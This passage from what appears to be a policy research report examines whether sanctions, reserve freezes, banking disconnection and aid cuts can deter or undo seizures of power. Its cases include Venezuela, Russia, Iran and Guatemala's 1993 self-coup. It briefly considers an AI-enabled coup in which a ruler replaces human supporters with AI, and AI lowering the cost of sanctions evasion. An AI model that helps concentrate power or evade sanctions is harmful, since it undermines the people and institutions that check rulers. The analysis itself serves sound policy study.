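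The International Monetary Fund stopped dealing with Venezuela in March 2019 because its members disagreed about who governed the country. Venezuela could then no longer use about $4.9 billion in Special Drawing Rights, a reserve asset that the IMF issues to its members (IntelliNews, *IMF says leadership recognition needed before Venezuela can tap $4.9bn reserves*, 2026). The IMF resumed dealings on 16 April 2026 (IMF, 2026). Its practice is to deal with a government once members with more than half of the voting power recognise it or deal with it themselves.

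The gold rose in value while Venezuela could not access it. Reuters' *Venezuela looks to UK-held gold reserves for reconstruction as inflation surges* (2026) gives an estimate of $4 billion for about 31 tonnes, roughly double the figure in the London case. In August 2026 a Venezuelan opposition negotiator described a plan to pass the proceeds through US Treasury accounts and spend them on rebuilding after the June earthquakes. In October Rodríguez demanded the gold back and complained of "excuses", according to Jamaica Observer's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026). On 27 November it was still in London. The ruling party announced that a British official would visit Caracas within days, and that government and opposition delegates would then travel to London together, according to Diario Libre's *Venezuela recibirá a delegado de Reino Unido* (2026).

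The refusal kept the gold from Maduro for eight years but did not remove him from power. It did give his successor a reason to negotiate with the opposition over how to spend the gold, although American military pressure also affected those talks.

### Russia's immobilised reserves

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their partners banned transactions with the Russian central bank, immobilising about $300 billion, nearly half of its reserves. No government doubted who ruled Russia, but recognition did not protect the reserves, because the states where the assets were held could prohibit their own banks from moving them.

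Most of the money, around €210 billion, was in the EU, mainly at Euroclear. Only about $5 billion was in the United States. Russia had cut its dollar holdings after the sanctions of 2014 but kept large amounts in euros, apparently without expecting Europe to freeze them. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze open-ended, where previously it had needed unanimous renewal every six months. EU leaders could not agree to use the assets to fund a large loan to Ukraine, and borrowed jointly instead.

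Switzerland's head of sanctions said on 24 November 2026 that Russian central bank assets there stood at 6.8 billion francs, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *Switzerland's frozen Russian asset haul climbs above $10B* (2026). Switzerland had released none of the assets, but the total had fallen 9 per cent in 18 months because the currencies in which they were held had lost value.

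The freeze did not stop the war. Russia still had gold at home and reserves in yuan, and it was selling oil and gas at high prices. Its current-account surplus of more than $200 billion in 2022 made up for much of the frozen reserves.

### Import cover

Economists often express reserves as import cover, the number of months of imports the reserves could pay for if no other foreign currency came in. A country with $12 billion of reserves and $2 billion of monthly imports has six months of cover. If foreign governments freeze two thirds of the reserves, the remaining $4 billion covers two months.

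Real countries also earn foreign currency and spend it on things other than imports. A better estimate divides usable reserves by the monthly gap between payments abroad and receipts from abroad. The table applies this to the same country after the freeze, when it has $4 billion in usable reserves left.

| Situation after the freeze | Monthly gap | Time until the money runs out |
|---|---:|---:|
| No export income | $2.0 billion | 2 months |
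| Exports still earn $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 8 months |
| Exports sell for 20% less and imports cost 20% more | $1.2 billion | 3.3 months |
| Exports earn $1.5 billion, but $1 billion a month leaves through debt payments and capital flight | $1.5 billion | 2.7 months |
| Exports earn $1.5 billion and the ruler cuts imports to match | None | No fixed limit |

The damage from a freeze on reserves depends mostly on a country's export income. It is far smaller for an oil exporter that can still sell its oil than for a country that depends on aid.

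Losing trade credit can sharply shorten the time a country's reserves last. Suppose foreign suppliers normally wait three months for payment and then start demanding cash on delivery. The country has to pay for new deliveries while settling old invoices, so its bill doubles to $4 billion a month. With no export income, its remaining reserves would last one month. Suppliers may do this because they have read about the coup, even if no government tells them to.

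A ruler can gain time by defaulting on foreign debts, banning citizens from taking money out of the country, borrowing from a friendly state or importing less, though each of these has drawbacks. Import cuts may leave hospitals without medicine long before they leave the army without parts, so a ruler who no longer fears unrest can cut imports further and make the reserves last longer.

A ruler can also prepare for sanctions in advance. Hugo Chávez brought about 160 tonnes of Venezuelan gold home in 2011 and 2012, years before the dispute over the country's gold in London. A leader planning a self-coup would already control the central bank, and could move reserves to friendlier countries and stock up on chips and spare parts. But moves on that scale are hard to hide, and other governments might see them as a warning.

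### How a payment crosses a border

Even a ruler with plenty of foreign currency needs banks willing to move it. Suppose a factory in his country buys $1 million of machine parts from a South Korean firm:

1. The factory asks its bank to pay, and the bank takes the equivalent in local currency from the factory's account.
2. The bank sends a message to its correspondent in New York, where it keeps a dollar account, asking it to pay the Korean firm's bank.
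3. The New York bank checks the names against US sanctions lists and deducts $1 million from the local bank's balance.
4. It transfers the money to another New York bank, where the Korean bank keeps its dollar account. The transfer usually runs through Fedwire or CHIPS, the two main American systems for large payments between banks.
5. The second New York bank adds $1 million to the Korean bank's balance and notifies it, and the Korean bank credits the firm.

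The payment messages normally travel over SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that connects more than 11,000 financial institutions. SWIFT does not move money. Payments settle when the New York banks change the balances, and the dollars never leave the American banking system.

Losing its dollar accounts restricts a bank more than losing SWIFT. Without SWIFT, a bank with an account in New York can still send payment instructions by slower means, but without dollar accounts it has no dollar balance to pay from.

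### Why secondary sanctions reach banks in third countries

A bank in Istanbul or Dubai usually breaks no local law by handling a sanctioned country's payments, but secondary sanctions still threaten it with a penalty. Anton Peez (2026), in *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide*, describes these sanctions as shutting foreign businesses out of the US market if they deal with the target. According to Peez, American financial sanctions are strong because most international transactions either involve banks with US branches or clear in dollars.

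A bank in Istanbul might earn a few per cent of its income from Russian customers, while losing its dollar accounts could ruin it. In December 2023 the United States threatened penalties against foreign banks that served Russia's defence industry. It did not need to punish many before banks in Turkey, China and the Emirates began to delay or reject Russian payments, including some for ordinary goods, and Turkish exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024.

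Banks often refuse more business than the law requires. Peez notes that banks and firms do this because the rules are complex and mistakes are costly, so sanctions relief takes effect slowly. Banks can start refusing a new ruler's business before any government has imposed sanctions, and a later agreement with the sanctioning governments may not bring them back.

The effect also depends on whether another financial centre takes over the business. After Singapore investigated its banks' dealings with Myanmar's army, the army's purchases of weapons and related supplies through Singapore fell from more than $110 million to about $10 million in a year. Tom Andrews, the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar, reported in 2024 that purchases through Thailand had more than doubled, to nearly $130 million, but that the army's total purchases through the formal banking system had still fallen by a third,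 to $253 million.

### What disconnection did to Iran and Russia

SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks in March 2012, after the EU banned it from serving them. Iranian oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, and the rial lost roughly half its market value in 2012. The EU's decision to stop buying Iranian oil and US threats against other buyers' banks also contributed to these losses. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and most of its banks returned to SWIFT the following year. Peez counts these joint sanctions as a success. They changed Iran's nuclear policy, but the regime stayed in office.

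In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement over European objections, and SWIFT again suspended Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports fell to a low of under half a million barrels a day, then later recovered to around 1.5 million, nearly all of it going to China, usually at a discount. China was a large enough supplier and customer to keep the Iranian state going, but Iran came to depend heavily on one buyer.

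The EU required SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks in March 2022 and more in June, but some banks that handled energy payments stayed connected. In April 2022 the IMF forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. Russia's statistics office eventually put the fall at under 2 per cent. Partial disconnection, high energy prices and an emergency rise in interest rates to 20 per cent help explain why the fall was smaller than forecast.

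Payments became slower and more expensive, and Russia moved most of its trade out of dollars and euros into yuan and roubles. In 2024 the central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, still called payment difficulties a main problem for foreign trade. Disconnection imposed a lasting economic cost on Russia, a large exporter, but did not threaten its ruler.

### Substitutes for the dollar system

China launched its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) in 2015 to settle payments in yuan. It handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024, an amount the dollar system CHIPS processes in under three weeks. CIPS is the most complete alternative because it both settles payments and sends messages, although many participants still use SWIFT for their messages. A ruler who relies on CIPS needs Chinese banks to accept his country's business and sellers elsewhere to accept yuan. Chinese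 banks rejected Russian payments after the American threat of December 2023, even though Beijing had not joined the sanctions.

Russia began building its own messaging network, SPFS, in 2014. By early 2024, about 160 foreign institutions from 20 countries had joined, far fewer than SWIFT has. SPFS carries only messages, so its users still need accounts with each other to move money. The EU has banned EU banks operating outside Russia from connecting, and the United States has warned that joining could expose a foreign bank to sanctions. Political goodwill alone does not make payments work. More than a year after Moscow recognised the Taliban, Afghanistan's foreign minister was still asking it to help with banking and payments between the two countries, Ariana News reported.

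Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep their value equal to that of a currency, usually the dollar. They can change hands without a correspondent bank, and by late 2025 some $300 billion of them were in circulation. The research firm Chainalysis counted more than $90 billion of transfers in under a year in A7A5, a token tied to the rouble. The same tokens can move many times, so that figure overstates the trade they paid for. A seller still has to accept the token and turn it into money for wages and taxes. The largest issuer, Tether, can also freeze its tokens and has done so at the request of US authorities, so its users are still exposed to US pressure.

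A government can sell gold without a bank, but it still needs a buyer and a refinery. From 2013 to 2016, early in Maduro's presidency, Venezuela sent 113 tonnes worth about $5.2 billion to Switzerland, according to Reuters' *Venezuela transported gold worth almost $5.20 billion to Switzerland* (2026). At the August 2026 valuation of the London gold, a country would have to ship about 15 tonnes a month to pay for $2 billion of monthly imports. Few countries could keep that up for long, and every shipment would depend on a foreign state letting it in.

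Barter can avoid money almost entirely. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that as much as $8.4 billion in Iranian oil revenue had gone the previous year through an arrangement that paid for Chinese construction work in Iran. That was a large share of Iran's oil income, but Iran could spend it only on what its Chinese partners offered. To barter for advanced chips, a ruler would have to find a country that made them, was willing to supply them and wanted what he had to trade.

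All these arrangements can keep a country trading, but they mostly change which foreigners the ruler depends on. He may get worse terms because the new partner knows he has few other options.

### How much evasion gets through

Sanctioned states also disguise transactions as ordinary trade. They use front companies, intermediaries in third countries, tankers with hidden ownership and cryptocurrency, including some that North Korea has stolen. The totals are large enough to matter but hard to measure. Concealed trade often still ran through the financial system that was supposed to exclude it. The US Treasury's financial-crime unit identified about $9 billion of suspected Iranian shadow-banking transactions in 2024 that had passed through American correspondent accounts.

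Swiss authorities had received reports of more than 870 suspected cases of sanctions evasion by November 2026, up from 600 a year and a half earlier, according to Report. The increase could reflect more evasion, better detection or more sanctions to evade.

AI could lower the cost of evading sanctions by doing much of the clerical work. Banks and investigators could use it too, and they hold more of the data needed to detect evasion. A ruler with far better AI than the banks might gain an advantage, but he would still need a counterparty who was willing or deceived, and goods that someone could deliver.

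### The growing split between the United States and Europe

Sanctions leave fewer alternatives when countries coordinate them. Peez argues that the United States and the EU have coordinated sanctions much less often under Donald Trump's second administration. In mid-May 2026, after the US-Israeli war against Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the United States temporarily allowed purchases of Russian and even Iranian oil to contain the cost. European governments were dismayed because the waivers weakened sanctions on Russia that they were still enforcing. Within the EU, Slovakia's government and Hungary's former one tried to soften sanctions, and enforcement falls to member states with very different capacities.

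Peez also describes a "slowly growing retreat" from the dollar and American financial institutions. He attributes it to successive US presidents' heavy use of financial sanctions, which has led potential targets to build alternatives in advance. The figures for CIPS and SPFS support this description. The alternatives are growing but are still too small for most banks to risk losing access to dollars.

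Public opinion may do more than governments to sustain sanctions. In polls that Peez cites, about 70 per cent of EU citizens supported the sanctions on Russia in spring 2026, and 69 per cent of Americans wanted to increase them. Support was over 90 per cent in Denmark and Sweden, but between 30 and 45 per cent in countries such as Cyprus, Greece and Bulgaria. Russia had invaded a neighbour, though, and voters might be much less willing to support sanctions over a self-coup that hurt nobody abroad.

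The United States can block many of a ruler's cross-border payments on its own. After it left the Iran nuclear agreement, Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX so that European firms could trade with Iran without dollars. INSTEX completed only one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. Companies that did business in the United States would not risk using it, even though their own governments supported it.

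How much of a ruler's reserves can be frozen depends on agreement among the governments where they are held, because each can freeze only what lies within its reach. If the EU had refused to act in 2022, most of Russia's immobilised money would have remained available. A ruler could hold euros if he expected trouble from the US but not the EU, or dollars if he expected the reverse. This is more likely to work if the US and the EU continue to diverge, provided that he guesses correctly which of them will object to him.

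## What statistical studies find about sanctions and regime survival

The sanctions on Iran changed its nuclear policy but not its regime, so people could call them a success or a failure depending on which outcome they wanted. Researchers have also looked for average effects across hundreds of cases. Their answers differ widely, partly because they measure different outcomes.

### Damage, concessions and downfall

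Sanctions can damage a country's economy, get its government to change a policy, or help bring down its ruler, but one of these outcomes does not guarantee another. An economy can shrink for years without the government changing its policy, and a ruler can give in on a policy to stay in power.

The evidence is strongest for economic damage. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, reviewed the research and found that sanctions usually do large and often lasting harm to the target's growth, trade and foreign investment, while the countries imposing them lose little. The harm is greater when many countries take part, or when a country imposing sanctions also puts pressure on third countries. They cite an estimate that American pressure on Cuba's other trading partners did Cuba more harm than the direct effect of the American sanctions. Some studies overstate the damage,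 though, because they leave out the extra business that targets do with other countries, as Russia did with China and India after 2022.

Economists often call sanctions effective if they damage the target's economy, while political scientists usually reserve the word for sanctions that achieve what the sender wanted. The two groups disagreed openly after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, when economists tended to argue that the economic damage would make Saddam Hussein withdraw within a year and many political scientists doubted it. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, scholars largely agreed by the time Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and almost all of them expected sanctions to hurt Russia's economy but not to make Russia withdraw.

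Iran got relief from sanctions by making concessions, but a ruler who has seized power cannot do the same and keep power if foreign governments demand that he step down. Felbermayr and colleagues report that sanctions over human rights succeed more often than sanctions that aim to change a regime, and explain that a target weighs the harm from sanctions against what it would have to give up. Foreign governments might therefore persuade a ruler to release political prisoners even if they could not persuade him to leave.

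### The Global Sanctions Data Base

The most comprehensive collection of sanctions cases is the Global Sanctions Data Base. Its fourth release contains 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*). They cover restrictions on trade, finance, travel, arms, military assistance and other dealings.

The researchers record which of nine objectives the sender announced in each case and classify the result for each objective as total success, partial success, negotiated settlement, failure or still in force. Many senders announce several objectives, so the numbers below add up to more than 1,547.

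| Announced objective | Cases, 1950–2023 |
|---|---:|
| Defend human rights | 455 |
| Promote democracy | 400 |
| Change a specific policy | 305 |
| End a war | 283 |
| Stop terrorism | 159 |
| Prevent a war | 154 |
| Destabilise a regime | 95 |
| End a territorial conflict | 79 |
| Other | 217 |

About 40 per cent of the human rights cases ended in total or partial success, 5 per cent in a settlement and 15 per cent in failure. The other 40 per cent were still in force. Sanctions therefore succeeded at least partly in about two thirds of the cases that had ended. Sanctions meant to change a specific policy failed more often than those with any other objective unrelated to security. Sanctions were more successful at preventing wars than at stopping them.

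Sanctions meant to destabilise a regime failed more often than they succeeded or led to a settlement. They made up more than a fifth of all sanctions in the 1950s but have become very rare, so most of the evidence about them comes from earlier decades. A government that wanted to reverse a coup today would more likely say that it was promoting democracy. José Caetano and two co-authors, whose work Felbermayr and colleagues summarise, found that targets were more likely to comply when the sender's objective was democracy, and less likely when it was regime change. The announced objective may differ from the real one, however, because a sender that privately wants a ruler gone can publicly ask for free elections.

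The success rates also depend on what the governments imposing sanctions say about them. The researchers judge outcomes from public documents and official announcements, and a government that wants to lift its sanctions has a reason to claim they worked. Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution about such claims, especially after many years, because the government's aims may have changed.

### Hufbauer, Pape and what counts as success

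The argument over success rates predates this database. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a case needed at least 3 on both. In the 1990 edition of their study, 40 of 115 cases met that standard.

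In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40 cases and accepted only five as successes. He attributed 18 to military force or the threat of it, and in eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession in question. He classed six as trade disputes and judged three impossible to decide. His count reduced the success rate of sanctions from 35 per cent to below 5 per cent. Felbermayr and colleagues put the rate in the Hufbauer research at around a quarter, rather than 35 per cent, and report that a later and fuller data set confirmed it.

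Much of this disagreement was about cases in which the target faced both sanctions and military pressure. Hufbauer and his co-authors counted a success if sanctions had contributed substantially, while Pape did so only if no other explanation was more credible. Pape's count is more relevant to governments that plan to use sanctions alone, because many of the successes he rejected involved a military threat. It is less useful to a government that would combine sanctions with military pressure.

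### How lost revenue could unseat a ruler

Most studies of rulers' survival under sanctions rely on the same mechanism:

1. A ruler stays in power by rewarding supporters and repressing opponents, and both cost money.
2. Some of that money comes from abroad, for instance as aid or through taxes on trade.
3. Sanctions reduce this income.
4. The ruler has less to spend on patronage, on the police and army, or on both.
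5. Supporters who expect less from him have more reason to back a rival, and opponents have less to fear.

The mechanism works through the people whose loyalty the ruler buys, and does not require a popular uprising.

How well sanctions work may depend on the kind of regime. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti (2023), in *Sanctions Effectiveness, Development and Regime Type*, explain a widely used classification by the political scientist Barbara Geddes. In a military regime, a group of officers decides who rules; in a single-party regime, one party controls access to office and policy; and in a personalist regime, access to office depends on one leader's discretion. Escribà-Folch and Wright (2010), in *Dealing with tyranny*, argue that personalist rulers and monarchs depend more than others on income from abroad to pay for patronage. Military and single-party regimes can respond to sanctions by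 collecting more tax at home and spending more on both rewards and repression. According to Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti, later research by Escribà-Folch and Wright suggests that oil income protects dictatorships of every kind.

Sanctions may also strengthen a ruler. Johan Galtung, who studied the sanctions on Rhodesia in the 1960s, argued that outside pressure could pull the target's society together. Julia Grauvogel and Christian von Soest found a similar effect in 2014, in a comparison of 120 episodes of sanctions on authoritarian regimes between 1990 and 2011. Sanctions helped regimes that could use foreign pressure to justify their rule. These regimes already had a strong claim to legitimacy, such as having led a revolution or a war of independence, and their countries had few economic and social ties to those imposing the sanctions.

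A new usurper may find it hard to rally citizens against sanctions, since his claim to legitimacy is usually weak and many of them may welcome the sanctions. An elected president who carries out a self-coup is in a better position because he can tell his voters that foreigners are punishing them for their choice.

A ruler can also profit from scarcity. If he controls imports, he decides who gets the little that comes in, and people who depend on his favour have less freedom to oppose him. Oechslin (2013), in *Targeting Autocrats*, notes that regimes under sanctions often adopt policies that make the harm to their own countries much worse. Such policies make sense if the ruler cares mainly about keeping power rather than about the country's prosperity. An economy's collapse under sanctions is therefore poor evidence that its ruler is about to fall.

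### Studies of how long rulers last

Researchers test these mechanisms by comparing how long rulers stay in office with and without sanctions. They usually estimate a hazard, the chance that a ruler who is still in office loses power in a given period. A ruler with a hazard of 10 per cent a year has a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years (0.9 to the fifth power). If sanctions raised his hazard by almost a third, to 13 per cent, he would still have a 50 per cent chance of lasting that long.

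Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, used data on many countries over many years and found that economic pressure destabilises the leaders it targets. He also argued that coercion can succeed only if it destabilises the leader, since a leader has little reason to give way if refusing does not endanger his position. His study was a reply to pessimists such as Pape, because sanctions that produced no concession might still have weakened the leader. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti report that the effect he found was slightly greater in democracies than in autocracies.

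Marinov's result would mislead if foreign governments tend to sanction leaders who are already in trouble. Suppose leaders under sanctions have a 15 per cent hazard of losing office because they had already lost support, while other leaders have a 10 per cent hazard. A simple comparison of the two groups would attribute the difference of five percentage points to sanctions even if they had no effect. Governments do have reasons to consider a leader's prospects. *Political relations, leader stability, and economic coercion*, a study of when countries use sanctions, treats concern about the target leader's political future as one influence on the decision.

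Licht (2015) addressed this problem by allowing for the possibility that leaders who face threats or sanctions run different risks from the start, and by using better data on how leaders lose office. The estimated effect became considerably smaller, and she concluded that sanctions rarely destabilise their targets. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti (2025), in *Aid Sanctions and Hybrid Regimes*, cite her work when they call the effect on autocrats slight. They add that leaders did not always leave because of mass protests, a party revolt or the threat of a coup. A leader under sanctions may leave for unrelated reasons, such as a scheduled retirement.

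The average effect of sanctions can hide differences between types of regime. Escribà-Folch and Wright studied sanctions and authoritarian regimes from 1960 to 1997, using survival models that corrected for how senders choose their targets. They found that sanctions made personalist dictators more likely to lose power, both through regular changes of leader and through irregular ones such as coups, but had little effect on leaders of single-party and military regimes. According to Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti, Dursun Peksen reached a similar conclusion in 2017 with different data. He found that personalist regimes were as responsive to pressure as democracies, while military and single-party regimes were more resistant. Because many countries under sanctions have party or military regimes, sanctions can seriously endanger some rulers even if their average effect is small.

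The ruler in Forethought's account of AI-enabled coups would be personalist in Geddes's terms, because everyone's access to office would depend on him. Escribà-Folch and Wright's findings suggest that sanctions should threaten him more than they threaten most dictators. But personalist rulers seem to be vulnerable because they must keep paying supporters who could desert them, and he would have fewer such supporters. The studies include no ruler who relies on so few supporters, so their averages are a poor guide to his chances of survival. They are a much better guide to the period before he has replaced his supporters with AI.

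Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018), in *Even Generals Need Friends*, studied leaders who took power through coups, the group most similar to the rulers discussed here. They used records of events to measure how domestic and foreign actors reacted to each coup, and newly collected data to measure how long the new leader stayed in power. They expected negative reactions to shorten a leader's rule, and found that international reactions greatly affected how long leaders lasted, particularly when the reactions came from strong actors. They also found tentative evidence that the reactions of individual states mattered most during the Cold War, and those of international organisations afterwards.

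This finding is more encouraging for foreign governments than Licht's, but both can be right. Licht studied how sanctions and threats affect leaders in general, many of whom had been in office for years. Thyne and colleagues studied foreign reactions to new rulers, who had not yet shown that they could govern. Those reactions can be statements or offers of support as well as sanctions. Officers who are still deciding whether to back a new ruler may care a great deal about whether powerful states will deal with him.

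Part of the association might also reflect reverse causation, since governments may condemn a coup more strongly when they expect it to fail. A president who carries out a self-coup is already in office, so he is not among the leaders whom a coup brought to power.

### Hybrid regimes and cuts in aid

Many governments are hybrid regimes, neither democracies nor full dictatorships. They hold multiparty elections and let the opposition sit in parliament, but they often violate civil rights and place few limits on the head of government. A self-coup can turn a democracy into such a regime long before it produces a dictatorship.

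Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti (2025) compared hybrid regimes with closed autocracies in 309 sanctions episodes between 1990 and 2018, where an episode was one sender's measures against one target for one violation. They included suspensions of foreign aid, which most sanctions databases cover poorly. They classified regimes both by Polity IV, an index that runs from −10 for the most autocratic countries to +10 for the most democratic, and by the Regimes of the World categories. An episode counted as progress if the target met at least part of the sender's demands. The table gives the share of episodes with progress, calculated from their regressions.

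| Measures and classification | Closed autocracies | Hybrid regimes | Episodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All sanctions, Polity IV | 33% | 61% | 227 |
| All sanctions, Regimes of the World | 32% | 60% | 305 |
| Aid suspensions only, Polity IV | 38% | 73% | 85 |
| Aid suspensions only, Regimes of the World | 41% | 70% | 103 |

Hybrid regimes conceded to sanctions almost twice as often as closed autocracies, and the gap was about the same under both classifications. But regime type explained only 7 or 8 per cent of the variation in outcomes across all sanctions, so it is a weak predictor of any particular case. Under the Regimes of the World classification, hybrid regimes dominated by a single party conceded about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for other hybrids. Personalist hybrids conceded about as often as the rest.

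Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti conclude that sanctions easily destabilise hybrid regimes. Their data do not show this directly, because the study measured concessions, not whether rulers lost power. They also chose not to judge how much the sanctions contributed to each concession, so a government's release of a few prisoners for its own reasons could count as progress. This makes their success rates much more generous than Pape's or even Hufbauer's.

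Several senders often punish the same conduct, and the study counts each sender's response as a separate episode. Twelve of the 309 episodes concern Fiji, and nine concern Haiti. A single concession that satisfied three senders would count as progress three times, so the data contain less independent evidence than the number of episodes suggests.

Wealth helped targets resist sanctions. Across all sanctions, a country with $10,000 more income per person was 11 to 17 percentage points less likely to make concessions, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. Each extra $100 billion of annual output was associated with a fall of about 1.5 points in the likelihood of concessions. This linear estimate cannot hold for very large economies, because it gives a closed autocracy no chance of conceding once its output reaches about $2.4 trillion. It therefore cannot be used to judge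 how the United States or China would respond, though it does suggest that sanctions work less well against larger economies.

For aid suspensions alone, the size of the economy made no detectable difference. In their 2023 study of the same episodes, Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti explain that a sanctioned country can find other buyers and suppliers, or trade illegally, while a government that loses its donors can seldom replace them. Cutting aid also saves the sender money. They advise rulers who fear sanctions to rely less on aid and more on trade. Withholding aid may thus be one of the most reliable forms of foreign refusal, but only against rulers whose countries receive it, which excludes the ruler of a rich country with its own AI industry.

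Like Escribà-Folch and Wright, Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti found in their 2023 study that single-party regimes are resistant to sanctions. They also found monarchies resistant, whereas Escribà-Folch and Wright had expected monarchs to be vulnerable because they rely on income from abroad. Only six of the 309 episodes involved a monarchy, which is too few to settle the matter.

### Seizures that never happened

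The success rates so far mostly describe sanctions that governments actually imposed. Governments usually threaten sanctions first, and a target that expects to give in eventually has good reason to do so before they begin. The targets that end up sanctioned are therefore disproportionately stubborn. Felbermayr and colleagues point out that early pessimism about sanctions rested on cases such as Cuba, which were famous because the sanctions had gone on for decades without success.

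The same selection can begin even earlier, when someone is still deciding whether to seize power. Suppose that 100 officers and politicians consider it:

- Thirty drop the idea because they expect other countries to isolate them.
- Twenty seize power but back down when foreign governments threaten sanctions.
- Fifty carry on and face sanctions, and ten of them later fall or give up power.

A researcher who studied only the sanctions that governments imposed would find that they worked in 10 cases out of 50, or 20 per cent. Including the threats would raise this to 30 cases out of 70, or 43 per cent. The researcher still could not measure the full effect, 60 cases out of 100, because nobody keeps a list of coups that people decided against.

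Researchers have been able to observe the threat stage using the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions data set, which records threats, unlike the Global Sanctions Data Base. Felbermayr and colleagues report that targets changed their policies in more than half of the cases when researchers counted threats as well as sanctions, compared with about a quarter when they counted sanctions alone. Threats worked better when the demands were clear and precise, the expected cost was high and people inside the target country could influence its policy. The last condition would not hold under a ruler who had silenced everyone at home.

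Their data also show slight signs of selection. Before the 1970s, large countries were slightly less likely to impose sanctions on much smaller countries than on those nearer their own size. Felbermayr and colleagues suspect that small countries used to give in to the threat, so only disputes between more equal opponents led to sanctions. As world trade grew, small countries could more easily do business elsewhere, so threats became less effective and large countries had to carry them out more often.

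The success rate for threats of sanctions probably overstates how well they would work against someone who has already taken power. It covers demands of every size, and a government gives up far less by changing a regulation than a ruler does by leaving office. A ruler who expects prison or death afterwards may accept almost any economic loss to stay in power.

Felbermayr and colleagues' conclusions about war suggest that the prospect of isolation would do more to deter a coup than isolation would do to reverse one. They see very good evidence that sanctions seldom make a state, especially an authoritarian one, stop military operations it has begun, but think the threat of sanctions might dissuade others from starting. They also argue that countries that threaten sanctions must sometimes impose them on targets who will not give way, since otherwise nobody would believe the next threat. On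 this view, sanctions on an entrenched ruler could be worthwhile even if they never remove him, because they could deter others from seizing power.

No one knows how many coups foreign refusal has prevented. Claims of unseen successes could be used to excuse almost any record of failure, so they need their own evidence. Records of which plans plotters abandoned, and why, would help, but plotters seldom leave them.

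## Foreign pressure in the first weeks after a seizure of power

Foreign pressure can work against a usurper at three stages. Before he acts, the prospect of isolation may deter him from trying (deterrence). In the days and weeks after he acts, foreign pressure may turn undecided soldiers, judges and business owners against him (obstruction). Once he has settled control, foreign governments can still make his rule poorer and more expensive in the hope that he eventually falls or gives way (attrition). Studies that follow rulers over many years mostly measure attrition.

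Obstruction is easier for foreigners than attrition because they only have to convince some influential people that they might ruin the economy. But they have little time. In *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a guide for American officials, Brewer (2026) argues that outsiders who want to reverse a coup have to isolate its leaders before they consolidate power. After that, she thinks, isolation alone rarely brings a transition, and officials usually have to bargain with the new rulers.

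### Guatemala, 25 May to 6 June 1993

Jorge Serrano, the elected president of Guatemala, attempted a coup in May 1993, about halfway through his term. His party held few seats in Congress, people were protesting over electricity prices, and a group of citizens and politicians had just accused him of corruption. According to Martínez (1993), in *The Coup All Knew Was Coming*, he took inspiration from Alberto Fujimori, the president of Peru, who had closed his own Congress in April 1992. The prospect of embargoes and aid cuts did not deter Serrano, partly because foreign pressure had achieved nothing against Fujimori or against the officers who had seized power in Haiti.

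On Tuesday 25 May, Serrano suspended the constitution and dissolved Congress and the Supreme Court. He had told the army's commanders the night before. President Bill Clinton called on him to reverse course, and the State Department said it would seek an emergency meeting of the Organization of American States (OAS) to consider sanctions, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported.

On 26 May the Constitutional Court ruled the seizure illegal, and Serrano answered that the court no longer existed. Troops kept the main newspapers off the newsstands. The blocked editions carried full-page advertisements against the coup, paid for by union activists, lawyers and some of the country's top business leaders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Guatemalan Leader Tightens Grip, Muzzles Press* (1993). The United States began reviewing its $67 million aid programme. Serrano laughed off his critics in an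 interview that day, but admitted he was worried about isolation.

On 27 May 1993 the United States suspended most of its aid to Guatemala. The cut covered cash for the government, training for the army and police, and food and development aid delivered through official channels, while aid through private groups continued (the Roanoke Times' *U.S. Suspends Aid to Guatemala* (1993)). The European Community suspended its aid a day later, and Japan followed within days. Caribbean and Central American ministers, meeting in Jamaica that week, jointly called for a return to constitutional order (communiqué of the *II Conferencia Ministerial de la CARICOM y Centroamérica*).

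By 29 May Serrano was promising to restore democratic rule as fast as possible. He made the promise a few hours before the OAS secretary-general landed in the capital, according to an Associated Press report in The Independent.

On 1 June the army removed him. Amnesty International's *Further information on UA 172/93* (1993) reports that the defence minister, General José Domingo García Samayoa, announced the president's resignation, and that the government's press department attributed it to an alliance of the army, opposition parties and others. The army's commanders then backed Vice-President Gustavo Espina, who had supported Serrano's coup. Congress refused to swear Espina in, and Secretary of State Warren Christopher again threatened trade sanctions unless Guatemala quickly restored democracy.

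On 4 June the army withdrew its support from Espina too, and the Constitutional Court ruled that his part in the coup disqualified him from the presidency. The next day Congress elected as president Ramiro de León Carpio, the human rights ombudsman, who had escaped from the police on the first morning of the coup. He took office on 6 June, and several countries restored their aid almost immediately.

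### How the threat reached the army

The aid at stake was modest, about $7 for each Guatemalan. Businesses worried more about trade. Under the Generalized System of Preferences, the United States let in certain goods from poorer countries without tariffs, and American labour groups wanted it to withdraw this benefit from Guatemala. The Christian Science Monitor's *Guatemalans and US Put Pressure On President to Restore Democracy* valued the affected exports at some $200 million a year, and Guatemalan business organisations thought that losing the preferences could eliminate 100,000 jobs. Two days into the coup, the newspaper still doubted that businesses cared enough to press Serrano.

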